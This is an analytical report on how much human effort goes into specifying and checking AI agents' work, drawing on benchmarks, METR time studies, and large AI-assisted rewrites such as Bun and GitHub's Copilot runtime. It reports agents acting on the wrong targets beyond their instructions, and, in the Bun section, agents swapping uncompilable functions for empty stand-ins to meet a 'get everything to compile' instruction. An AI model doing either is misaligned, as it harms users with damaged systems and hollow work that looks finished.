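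Vague details in a specification can hurt an agent's performance more than missing ones. In one office task, the agent has to colour the top row of a spreadsheet "skyblue (#87CEEB)". The researchers tried deleting such details and also replacing them with phrases like "a specific shade of blue". In a test with one model, the success rate over three tries was 29.6% after deletion and 19.2% with the vague phrases. They suggest that agents guess confidently when a phrase is vague, but may notice that something is missing when the detail is deleted. In *AM-Bench*, however, vague instructions led to better results than missing ones. This is probably because its vague versions keep some of the information, such as the ban on clearly secret material, whereas "a specific shade of blue" gives almost no information about the shade.

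### The old one

Both experiments mostly measured whether agents completed tasks correctly. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what else agents might change along the way. They took 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an unused branch of code or restarting a service, and varied how clearly the instructions stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test area or a live system shared with other people. This gave 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 in all. The agents did not need permission for individual actions.

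Unclear targets did by far the most harm. When the instructions named a unique target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. When the instructions used a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several candidates, that share fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of runs the agent acted on something it should have left alone. Unclear wording about the action itself did less harm, lowering the share of runs with only the right action from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

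Depending on the model and harness, agents touched the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs. The models were fairly small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and today's best models might guess better from the surrounding files. But if four branches are equally old, even a very capable agent can't tell which one the user means.

Most of the cargo-bike calls only read and report, so a wrong target would put errors in a table, not delete a database. Still, the phrase "the manufacturer's main cargo bike" might match three models. Ji and colleagues consider naming the exact target the easiest precaution a user can take. It takes few words, but someone has to know the name.

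### Guidance from a specialist

Other experiments add text. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested folders of written guidance, sometimes with small programs attached, that explain how to do a type of task. Developers call these folders "skills", but this report calls them "guides" to avoid confusion with the skill claim. The benchmark has 87 tasks, nearly all of which would take a specialist more than an hour. Averaged over 18 combinations of model and harness, agents solved 33.9% of the tasks without guides and 50.5% with guides that people had prepared.

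In one task, agents had to identify places at risk of flooding from records of river flow. Without a guide, they succeeded 1.9% of the time, because they made up thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. They succeeded 68.5% of the time with a guide that named the United States Geological Survey's standard distribution, the Log-Pearson Type III, and explained how to compute it.

This is good evidence for part of the skill claim. The decisive fact is short, but a decomposer who knew no hydrology would not have thought to write it down. The method was very likely in the models' training data, yet they did not use it, so a model's general knowledge can't always replace the decomposer's. But the person who writes a guide need not be the one who uses it. Contributors drew on existing guides or their own experience to describe a whole class of problems, and a firm could similarly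 pay a hydrologist once to write a page that junior staff attach to every flood report.

The average gain of 16.6 percentage points is probably optimistic. Li and colleagues chose high-quality guides and rejected tasks on which guidance made no measurable difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide whether to open the same guides, and when irrelevant guides were available alongside the useful ones. A decomposer who puts the guidance directly into the specification avoids both problems.

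Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found much less benefit from a related practice. More than 60,000 public software projects contain a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how the project is organised, which tools to use and what conventions to follow. The researchers ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had added such a file, both with and without it. The file raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.21), and raised the cost of running the agents by up to 19%.

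Part of the reason may be how the researchers prepared the tasks. Many of the original requests were too imprecise to test, so a model rewrote each one as a detailed description with its own specification section, which may have left little for the file to add. The researchers also judged success by whether the code passed its tests, and code can pass without following most of a team's conventions. The agents did follow the files. For example, they used the tool uv about 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. A team that cares about such conventions might therefore value the file even if it doesn't increase the number of solved tasks.

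The effect of context files on cost is also unsettled, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which the files made agents more efficient.

### When more text doesn't help

Some added text only repeats what the agent can find out on its own. Many of the AGENTS.md files describe the project's folders, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with such a file reached the relevant code no sooner than agents without one. Instructions in the files also led agents to run more tests and open more files, even when the task didn't require it.

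On 13 of the 87 tasks that Li and colleagues used, agents did worse with a guide than without one. In the cases they examined, the guide recommended a heavier method than the task needed, steered the agent away from an approach that would have worked, or relied on software the agent couldn't debug. The laser builders had a similar problem when they believed their electrodes had to be machined very accurately.

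Length may matter less than the difference between short and long guides suggests. Short and medium guides raised success by 19.0 and 21.5 points, and the longest raised it by only 0.7, but only five tasks had guides in the longest group. Nobody tested a long and a short guide on the same task, so a guide of any length may have helped less on those five tasks. The length of the AGENTS.md files had no significant effect.

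None of these experiments timed the people who wrote the instructions, so they can't test the share claim. The prohibitions in the complete version of the meeting task are about thirty words long. Anyone could type them in a minute, but it might take a conversation with the security team or an accident to find out that the agent needs them. The benchmarks measure how much harm a gap does, and even a very harmful gap may take only seconds to fill.

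### If the model asks

An obvious reply is that the decomposer doesn't need to foresee every gap, because the model can ask. *AM-Bench* counted how often its agents did so. It also estimated what would have happened if somebody had answered, using

**estimated success = average of [(1 − C) × J + C × F]**

C is 1 if the agent asked a question during the run and 0 if it didn't, and J is 1 if the run succeeded. F is how often the same model and harness succeeded at that task with complete instructions. The formula keeps J for runs without a question and replaces it with F for runs with one.

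| What was unclear | Runs with a question | Actual success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal vague | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

In the last row no run succeeded, so only the second term counts. Agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and F averaged 64.8% for those runs, which gives 0.049 × 0.648 = 3.2%. This estimate is generous because it assumes a complete answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

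Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a second model that had the original instructions and would reveal only the deleted parts. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three tries, averaged over the models.

| Tasks | Complete instructions | With gaps | With gaps and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% |
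| Software repair | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Answers recovered over half of the loss in the first group, about a fifth in the second and a third in the last. The last two figures are rough because some tasks appear in several variants. Models differed widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in at least 81% of its runs on each benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked about software repairs. When questions didn't help, the agent had often combined several into one or asked too few.

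A decomposer can influence how often an agent asks questions by adding one sentence about the user. When the researchers told an agent that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124, and the benefit from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points of progress on the tasks. The harness also affects how often a model asks. Ji and colleagues found that one model asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness and in 10.5% in another.

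Agents in *AM-Bench* rarely asked about constraints, but in the online-tool tasks, answers raised success by 29 to 45 points when a constraint was missing. These results seem to disagree, probably because the studies use "constraint" to mean different things. Pu and colleagues mostly removed details whose absence is noticeable. For example, an agent that has to list the "top customers" can see that the instructions don't specify how many to list or how to rank them. When a prohibition is missing, the instructions still look complete.

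They also discarded any variant that still made sense as a different task, such as "find all users between 18 and 34" shortened to "find all users". The price specification also still makes sense without its line about Manufacturer F, so their figures don't measure how often an agent would ask for the missing information.

Ji and colleagues observed something similar. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, since they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. As the intended action became vaguer, they asked more often up to a point, then less often at the vaguest level. The prospect of wider damage made little difference to how often they asked.

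Asking also requires someone who can answer. The simulated user always had the deleted information, and nobody measured how much time and effort answering would have taken a person. An employee of the bike maker could answer "Are any of these companies not competitors?" in seconds. "Which distribution should I fit to the flood data?" is a question for a hydrologist, though a novice who replied "whichever one the government uses" would also have given a fairly good answer. Agents that asked questions usually asked one or two per run, so twelve calls might interrupt someone a dozen or more times, with some time lost after each interruption in returning to other work.

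### If the model writes the draft

A decomposer could also approve a specification drafted by the model. The nearest evidence is a further test by Li and colleagues, in which one agent wrote a guide and a fresh agent used it to do the task. Across three combinations of model and harness, success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no guide. Guides prepared by people raised the same agents' success by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026) reports that agent-written guides lowered success by only 1.3 points in an earlier edition of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the tasks changed between editions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but neither shows a benefit.

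Much of the loss had little to do with the guides' contents. The researchers examined 12 runs with two of the combinations, and in 10 of them the second agent never opened the guide. With the third combination, writing the guide sometimes used up effort that the task needed. These failures would not affect a specification that goes straight into the call.

Wrong information in a guide misled an agent in one task, which was to calculate the mass of an object from a three-dimensional scan. The first agent wrote in its guide, as a critical warning, that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and included a program that converted them. The second agent ran the program without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The guide prepared by a person warned against this assumption. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the scoring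 to also accept answers based on millimetres, so the units had evidently been unclear from the start.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tested AGENTS.md files that agents had written. These did significantly worse than the developers' own files (p = 0.038), and using a stronger model to write them did not reliably help.

Neither study had a person read the drafts, so the proposal to draft and approve remains untested. A reviewer could have corrected the millimetres quickly, but only if they knew where the scan came from. Omissions such as Manufacturer F are harder to spot in a draft, so the analyst could require every draft to include a blank line headed "What to leave out" and fill it in personally. This would take a minute per call, but none of these experiments tried it.

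## How much human time goes into instructing and checking AI

Most measurements of how people divide their time when they work with AI come from software development. Researchers have labelled recordings of developers' screens, counted what developers finished over more than two years, and asked them how their work has changed. A few engineers have also published the sizes and durations of very large projects they did with AI.

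### Eighty-four hours of screen recordings

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks. The developers chose real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took about two hours on average, and 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

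Those tools are now nearly two years old, so the 19% is weak evidence about such work in late 2026. The screen recordings are more useful because they show how developers spent their time. The researchers labelled 128 recordings in steps of about ten seconds, then discarded those with faults such as missing footage, leaving 74 tasks and 84 hours. In the 44 tasks where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it, or about 11 minutes and 5 minutes of a two-hour task. Prompting, which was labelled separately, also took time, while coding and searching for information took a smaller share than in the tasks without AI.

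Reviewing and waiting can't explain the whole slowdown. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and waiting take 13% of the 119 minutes, or about 15, which leaves 104 minutes for everything else, more than the entire task took without AI. Some of the extra time presumably went into prompting, and some into idling, which also took a somewhat larger share when developers had AI. The calculation is rough because the shares come from a minority of the tasks.

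Prompting time is a poor measure of specification time. It leaves out time a developer spends reading a file to work out what to ask for, which is labeled as reading, and it includes time spent typing messages like "that didn't work, try again," which specify almost nothing.

The trial's design also left out much of the time spent specifying tasks. Developers had to list and describe their tasks before the coin flip, and METR asked them to break anything longer than two hours into smaller pieces if they could. So the planning, and some of the writing, happened before timing began. METR paid for at most two hours of drawing up the list, against 20 to 40 hours of tasks, so the paid preparation was at most 5% to 10% as long as the work. This isn't an estimate of how long specifying takes, because METR let developers keep the descriptions short and many of the tasks were existing bug reports.

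### What the developers kept in their heads

Becker and colleagues list unwritten knowledge of the project among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. One developer found that the AI behaved like a new contributor and didn't choose the right place to make edits. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older data, but said this was "very hard to give" the model as context. This evidence comes from developers' notes and interviews, so it doesn't show how many minutes the missing knowledge added.

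Tacit knowledge can make the share of time people spend on specifications look small. A developer who doesn't write down the rule about old data spends no time writing it, but then spends time repairing the code that breaks it. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of them reported often having to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did the task himself. That whole hour counts as repair in the time account, however it was labeled in the recording. A low share of time spent writing specifications may therefore mean that they are quick to write, or that people wrote too little.

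AI was more useful where the developers knew less. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when somebody saves a change to a project, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. AI slowed developers down more on tasks they rated as familiar. This fits Gonzalez's condition that specifying the work must take less effort than doing it, which is hard to meet when somebody can make a change from memory in five minutes.

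### A second trial that METR didn't trust

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw results in February but called them an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
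| Ten of the original 16 | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the raw figures can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the figures understate the benefit. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks skews the experiment toward those on which AI helps less. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse.

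METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considered its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

Some developers also had trouble reporting how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some ran several agents at once. In the 2025 recordings, researchers could see on the screen when a developer lost time waiting. Today, somebody who waits an hour for an agent may lose only the minute or two it takes to remember what the agent was doing. The time account counts a person's minutes, not the hours that pass. If the cargo-bike analyst ran the price and subsidy calls at the same time and wrote the dealer specification while they ran, timing each call separately would count some minutes twice.

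### Did the effort move to specifying or to reviewing?

Two longer studies each followed a group of developers over time as they took up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

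The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with further use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also gave them unlimited access to the tools, which most companies may not do.

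The load on each reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without commenting. Effort may not have moved to reviewing, because a person who approves twice as many changes without comment may spend no more time on them than before. The company reversed changes no more often than it used to, so by that measure the lighter reviews did no detectable damage.

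Such logs record how many lines the tools wrote and how many *tokens* (the fragments of text that models process) developers paid for, but not how long developers spent specifying a task. The doubling of pull requests does limit how long that could have been. At most a fifth of the increase came from extra working days, so unless developers also worked longer days or dropped other duties, the average time an author spent on a pull request, including writing instructions, must have fallen by roughly 40% to 50%. Writing specifications can't have added much to the old workload, but it could still take up most of the time now spent on each pull request.

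In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers who used AI assistants, once in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both questionnaires. Most felt that they spent less time on the development tasks in the questionnaire, and 82% felt that they spent less time writing code. The balance of their work shifted modestly from creating code toward verifying it. Vella and Blincoe suggest that part of the saved time goes into what they call *supervisory engineering work*, which means directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors.

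Supervisory work includes both directing, which is close to specifying, and evaluating, which is checking, so a developer who does much more of it might be doing more of either. Participants rated six tasks (designing, writing, refactoring, reviewing, testing and debugging), but instructing the AI wasn't one of them, so the ratings can't show whether it had grown. Participants could mention it only when they described in their own words how their workflow had changed. People are also poor judges of their own time. Developers in METR's first trial, which overlapped with the second questionnaire, were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

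Neither study supports the claim that specifying has become most of developers' work, but neither measured how much time developers spend on it. There is better evidence that developers now produce more code than their colleagues can read carefully.

### Bun, 535,000 lines in 11 days

Large projects also provide evidence, since the people who run them sometimes report how long each stage took. Many recent ones are rewrites, which programmers used to regard as reckless. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites Joel Spolsky, who called Netscape's rewrite the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. It lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that have rewritten major programs in the past few months or are doing so.

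Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is the best documented case. Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and it kept having memory errors. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many errors of this kind. He estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite the 535,496 lines of Zig by hand. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Fable 5 (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

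The agents could learn what the new program should do from the 1,448 files of Zig code and from Bun's test suite, which contains about a million individual checks. Bun's developers had written the suite in TypeScript, so the tests worked on the Rust version without changes. An agent building Symphony from its document, by contrast, had no earlier version to imitate.

Sumner himself wrote little by comparison. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Three hours is about seven seconds for each of the 1,448 files. He then had agents work out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory and record the answers in a table for other agents to use. He read the documents and tried the process on three files before running it on the rest.

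The port resembled a decomposed workflow in some ways. Sumner chose the stages, and within each stage many separate AI calls worked on small parts. One call translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing calls received the changed code but none of the reasoning behind it, so they were less likely to share the translator's assumptions. But Sumner didn't have to define the parts, because the old program was already divided into files. Unlike the cargo-bike analyst, he also didn't inspect each result. Sumner counted about 16,000 compiler errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing those errors took about 12 hours.

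Gaps in the instructions showed up only once the agents were running. Agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Agents told to get everything to compile replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, and some wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Each of these rules takes a line to write, but Sumner learned that he needed them by watching what went wrong. Many people would discover a missing prohibition like those in *AM-Bench* the same way.

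He reports that he monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their output and having Claude change the workflows, but he does not say how many hours this took. If it took seven eight-hour days, or 56 hours, the total with the three hours of discussion is 59 hours. The share of that time spent on specification depends on how much of the monitoring was spent deciding on new instructions.

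| Part of the monitoring spent on new instructions | Specification as a share of his time |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| A quarter | 29% |
| Half | 53% |

The share claim is clearly false for the writing Sumner did in advance. It could be true if it also covers instructions he added after something went wrong, though in the time account that work is mostly repair.

The 11-day figure also warrants caution. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has an interest in an impressive result. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that, as of 27 July, Bun had had no new release since 12 May, the longest gap in years. Open pull requests from Bun's automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Some may be improvements unrelated to the port, but somebody still has to decide what to do with them, and the 11 days don't include that time. Lockwood also puts the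 price of the AI at $165,000.

The low figure for advance writing is a poor guide to how much a new program would need. Sumner began Bun in 2021 and spent a year writing the first version himself, without AI. He and his colleagues spent the following years deciding what it should do and recording the decisions in code and tests. The port reused all of this work. The cargo-bike analyst's Belgian report would be quick to specify for the same reason. The programmer Willison (2026) called the port an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Sumner's years with the program probably also explain why three hours were enough, since a newcomer might not have known which patterns to discuss.

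### GitHub's 128 pull requests

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust piece by piece and kept releasing new versions throughout. Sumner had instead translated everything at once, because he thought that moving step by step would leave temporary code behind. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub's migration involved 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and a bridge that let the old and new code work together in the meantime.

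GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime to Rust produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Coding agents wrote most of it for about $120,000 in tokens, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, since Stephen Toub drove the port but his teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that other programs use. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents.

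As with Bun, the old program already defined most of what the new one had to do, and the tests could check that the new one did it. People still had to decide the order of the pieces and the interfaces between old and new code at each stage. GitHub needed more of these interfaces than Sumner did because it divided the work over time. These decisions are probably the closest part of the job to what a decomposer adds to an ordinary brief.

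Reviewing must have taken more time than specifying if the reviewers took it seriously. The 128 pull requests averaged at least 6,250 lines of new code and arrived at almost nine a week. At 500 lines an hour (an invented but plausible speed), one person would need 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, to read all the code once. Jovanović notes that no human read all of it. So for ports like this one, checking takes more of people's time than specifying unless they leave most of the checking to tests and other AI calls. If they do, they spend little time on either task, and which takes longer matters less.

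### Rebuilding games from the finished program

Hobbyists who recover the source code of commercial video games have an even more complete specification in the finished game, which contains the machine's instructions but not the code its developers wrote. An agent doing this work can compile its attempt, see where it differs from the real game, and try again without asking anyone.

The goal is so narrow that hardly anyone needs to write down what such a program should do, so the share claim should fail here more clearly than for a port like Bun's. A match with the original shows that the new code behaves like the old, but not that anybody can understand it. Finished programs usually lack the names and comments that the developers gave their code, so a hobbyist who wants to add a level has to work out what each part is for. Naur considered this knowledge the main product of programming.

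### A team that had to write down its habits

Someone building new features has no old version to copy. In Atomic Object's *AI Agents*, a developer at the software consultancy describes a project in which the team wrote specifications for agents to implement. The team had expected to write more documentation than usual, but was surprised by how much time went into writing down what developers had always picked up by working together.

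The team had instructed the agents to write tests first, for example. This worked well until the tasks became smaller. When asked for a slight change to the look of a page, the agents also added several tests and changed the surrounding specifications. The extra work was correct but out of proportion. An experienced colleague would have known to skip it, but the developers had never explained this to anyone. They replaced the broad instruction with examples of changes that do and don't need tests, and with references to code they liked. Ryle's chess player had a similar difficulty with his maxims. Examples probably help because they show the rule and its application together.

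The team used to settle names, data and the boundaries between services in conversation, but now it drew diagrams of these decisions and stored them next to the code before an agent started. The guidance grew until it was hard to find anything in it, and somebody had to decide whether each new lesson belonged in a specification, a guide or an example. The developer also stopped reviewing every generated document with equal care after noticing that some were only for the agents. The time account barely covers this work, which isn't part of any single specification and grows with the collection of documents.

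The developer writes that on a short project, keeping all this documentation up to date sometimes "felt like as much work as implementing the feature itself". If that is accurate and the team did nothing else, documentation took half of its time. Any time spent on review would bring the share below half. But the developer may have been comparing the upkeep with writing the feature by hand, in which case upkeep could have been nearly all the work left for the team. The developer gives no hours, so we can't tell which is right. Still, the remark makes the share claim most plausible for this kind of work, at least at the beginning. The agents became much more consistent as the project matured, and the developer wouldn't want to start again from nothing.

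Much of what this team wrote down was relational knowledge in Collins's sense. The developers could explain it once they noticed that the agents lacked it, but they noticed only when the agents made mistakes. The same would probably happen to the cargo-bike analyst on a first report for a new client. The summary might include a page on the history of the cargo bike, and the analyst would realise only then that this client never reads background.

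### Why nobody can state the share yet

All this evidence concerns software, where code is easy to count and tests can do much of the checking. A market report has no test suite, so the analyst has to check most of it by reading, and checking may take a larger share of human time than it does in a software port. Writing specifications would then take a smaller share, even if it took just as long.

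The people in these studies mostly weren't using decomposed workflows either. METR's first developers went back and forth with an assistant inside their editor. Atomic Object's team gave agents whole features, so it had to explain its habits whether or not it split the work. There is no record from any of these projects of what the same people would have written if they had delegated the whole task. Without that comparison, nobody can subtract the ordinary brief, as the earlier example did with its 45 minutes, to see how much splitting the task added.

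Even a perfect recording would leave some minutes hard to classify. When the analyst reads the price table, notices that two manufacturers sell their batteries separately and adds a line about batteries, the analyst is checking one call and planning the next at the same time. Researchers could ask people to say aloud what they are doing, or to explain each change to an instruction afterwards. They could then report the share of time spent on specification twice, once counting the doubtful minutes as specification and once leaving them out. If it stayed above half both times, the share claim would hold for that task.

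METR is considering a design that would suit this purpose. Developers would all get the same task, instead of choosing their own, and do it with or without AI. Researchers could add two groups, one that has to split the task into short calls and one that hands it over whole, and time everything from the first reading of the problem. But participants who don't know the project would need a written introduction, which the researchers would have to write themselves. Much of the local knowledge would then be written down before timing began, as METR's task descriptions were in 2025.

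## Comparisons of experts and novices who direct AI

To test the skill claim directly, researchers would give experts and novices the same long task, ask each to split it and write the specifications, and compare the results. Several studies cover parts of this test. Some compare people who know a software project well with those who know it less well, and others measure how people direct AI on puzzles that need no professional knowledge.

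### Thirty-three issues at Microsoft

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using the agent in Cursor, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers worked on 33 open issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in public software projects they had contributed to before. Sessions lasted about an hour, and the developers judged for themselves whether a fix was good enough to submit. They dropped four issues for outside reasons and succeeded on 16 of the other 29.

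Some developers gave the agent the whole issue description and asked it to solve everything. Others divided the issue into subtasks and moved on to the next one when they were satisfied with the last.

| | Handed over whole | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 38% | 83% |
| Average prompts per issue | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Issues for which the developer read existing code | 60% | 83% |
| Requests for code that included expert knowledge | 47% | 64% |

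The difference in success rates is large, but it is based on few cases. Kumar and colleagues don't give the counts behind the two rates, but 10 of 12 and 6 of 16 would fit and would nearly match the overall total. With those counts, three more failures among the split issues would have cut their success rate from 83% to 58%.

The developers also chose their own approach. One reported trusting the agent with self-contained issues but having to point it in the right direction when an issue involved several parts of the code. If the others did the same, the split issues were the harder ones, and the table understates the benefit of splitting. But a developer has to understand an issue fairly well to split it, and that understanding makes them more likely to solve it anyway, which would make the table overstate the benefit. The study can't show which effect was stronger.

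These workflows also weren't quite decomposed, because the agent could see the earlier parts of the conversation. The developers therefore didn't have to write down everything that one part needed from another. They wrote four more prompts per issue, much less extra writing than the cargo-bike analyst's twelve separate specifications.

Kumar and colleagues also recorded whether developers gave the agent *expert knowledge*, which they defined as knowledge about implementation or conventions that developers had from experience with the project and the agent couldn't get from the issue or its surroundings. For example, one developer told the agent that the project doesn't usually set an upper bound. Developers solved 14 of the 22 issues for which they supplied such knowledge and 2 of the 7 for which they didn't. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five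 (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.19), so the difference could easily be luck.

Most of this expert knowledge is local knowledge as defined here. Developers who had made more than ten changes to the project in the previous four months included such knowledge in 70% of their requests for code, compared with 48% for other developers. The study is therefore better evidence about familiarity with a project than about programming skill.

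Developers often supplied their knowledge late. They included it in 49% of requests for new code and in 65% of requests to correct code the agent had already written. For the 12 participants in managerial roles, the figures were 45% and 75%. Seeing a wrong answer probably reminded people of things they hadn't thought to mention, as an unwanted row for Manufacturer F would remind the cargo-bike analyst.

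None of the 19 participants was a novice, and the agent they used is now well behind the best agents. Current agents could probably solve more of these issues without splitting them, so splitting would help less. Kumar and colleagues warned against generalising from so small a sample.

### The same issues, with and without knowing the project

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) includes a small comparison between insiders and outsiders. METR timed the staff who maintain one of its code repositories as they solved five real issues from it, and had outside contractors attempt the same issues. Maintainers then graded the solutions from 0 (wrong and in need of a fundamental redesign) to 1 (ready to use).

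| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a script that fails because of a missing file or folder | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 |
| Add reweighting to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 |
| One half of an issue that contained two separate jobs | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 |

In total, the maintainers needed 35 minutes and the contractors 356, about ten times as long. METR thinks its expert contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so much of the difference must come from knowing the repository. Some of it came from gaps in general knowledge, because contractors had to find out what the data-tracking tool DVC was or remind themselves how bootstrapping, a common statistical method, works.

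The AI models that METR tried, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, consistently showed knowledge of the tools and techniques but did poorly with the wider context of the code. In about 30 attempts, they never managed to write the comments that took a maintainer five minutes. These models are old now, but their results suggest that a person could usefully add context. A maintainer who had forgotten how bootstrapping works could have asked the model, but a contractor who knew bootstrapping well would still have lacked the context, and the model could not have supplied it.

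The reweighting job shows how much a short instruction can depend on the reader's knowledge. Its one-sentence description was that the bootstrapping currently "does not reweight runs". From this, a maintainer produced a fully acceptable solution in 20 minutes, while a contractor worked for almost two hours and scored 0.25. Only someone who knew what the maintainer knew could have written a specification that worked for the contractor.

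This favours a version of the skill claim in which being informed matters more than being skilled. The evidence is thin because it covers only four jobs from one repository, and the contractor did one of them in a slightly different form. METR also timed people doing the work, and someone who does a job ten times faster isn't necessarily ten times better at describing it.

A job that takes an insider five minutes is hardly worth specifying for an AI, as with the familiar tasks in METR's trial with experienced developers. An outsider could save more than an hour by delegating the same job but is less able to write the specification.

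### A separate skill of directing

Ryle thought that a person might give good advice about something without being able to do it. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked for something similar in data on 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form,

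**chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

Riedl and Weidmann estimated one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and found that the two were distinct. On their scale, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a person one unit better has a 73% chance.

Riedl and Weidmann report that people with stronger *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know, did better with AI but no better on their own. Specification writers seem to need this ability, since they have to guess which facts the reader lacks. People with the highest general ability did best overall, while those with less ability gained the most from AI.

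The average gain was 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. People may gain this much without directing the AI well. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that comparing people alone with people using AI doesn't show whether the two complement each other or the AI replaces the person. For example, someone who can't solve a puzzle gains a great deal by copying the model's answer. The questions were also already written, so participants had less to specify than the cargo-bike analyst, who has to decide what to ask.

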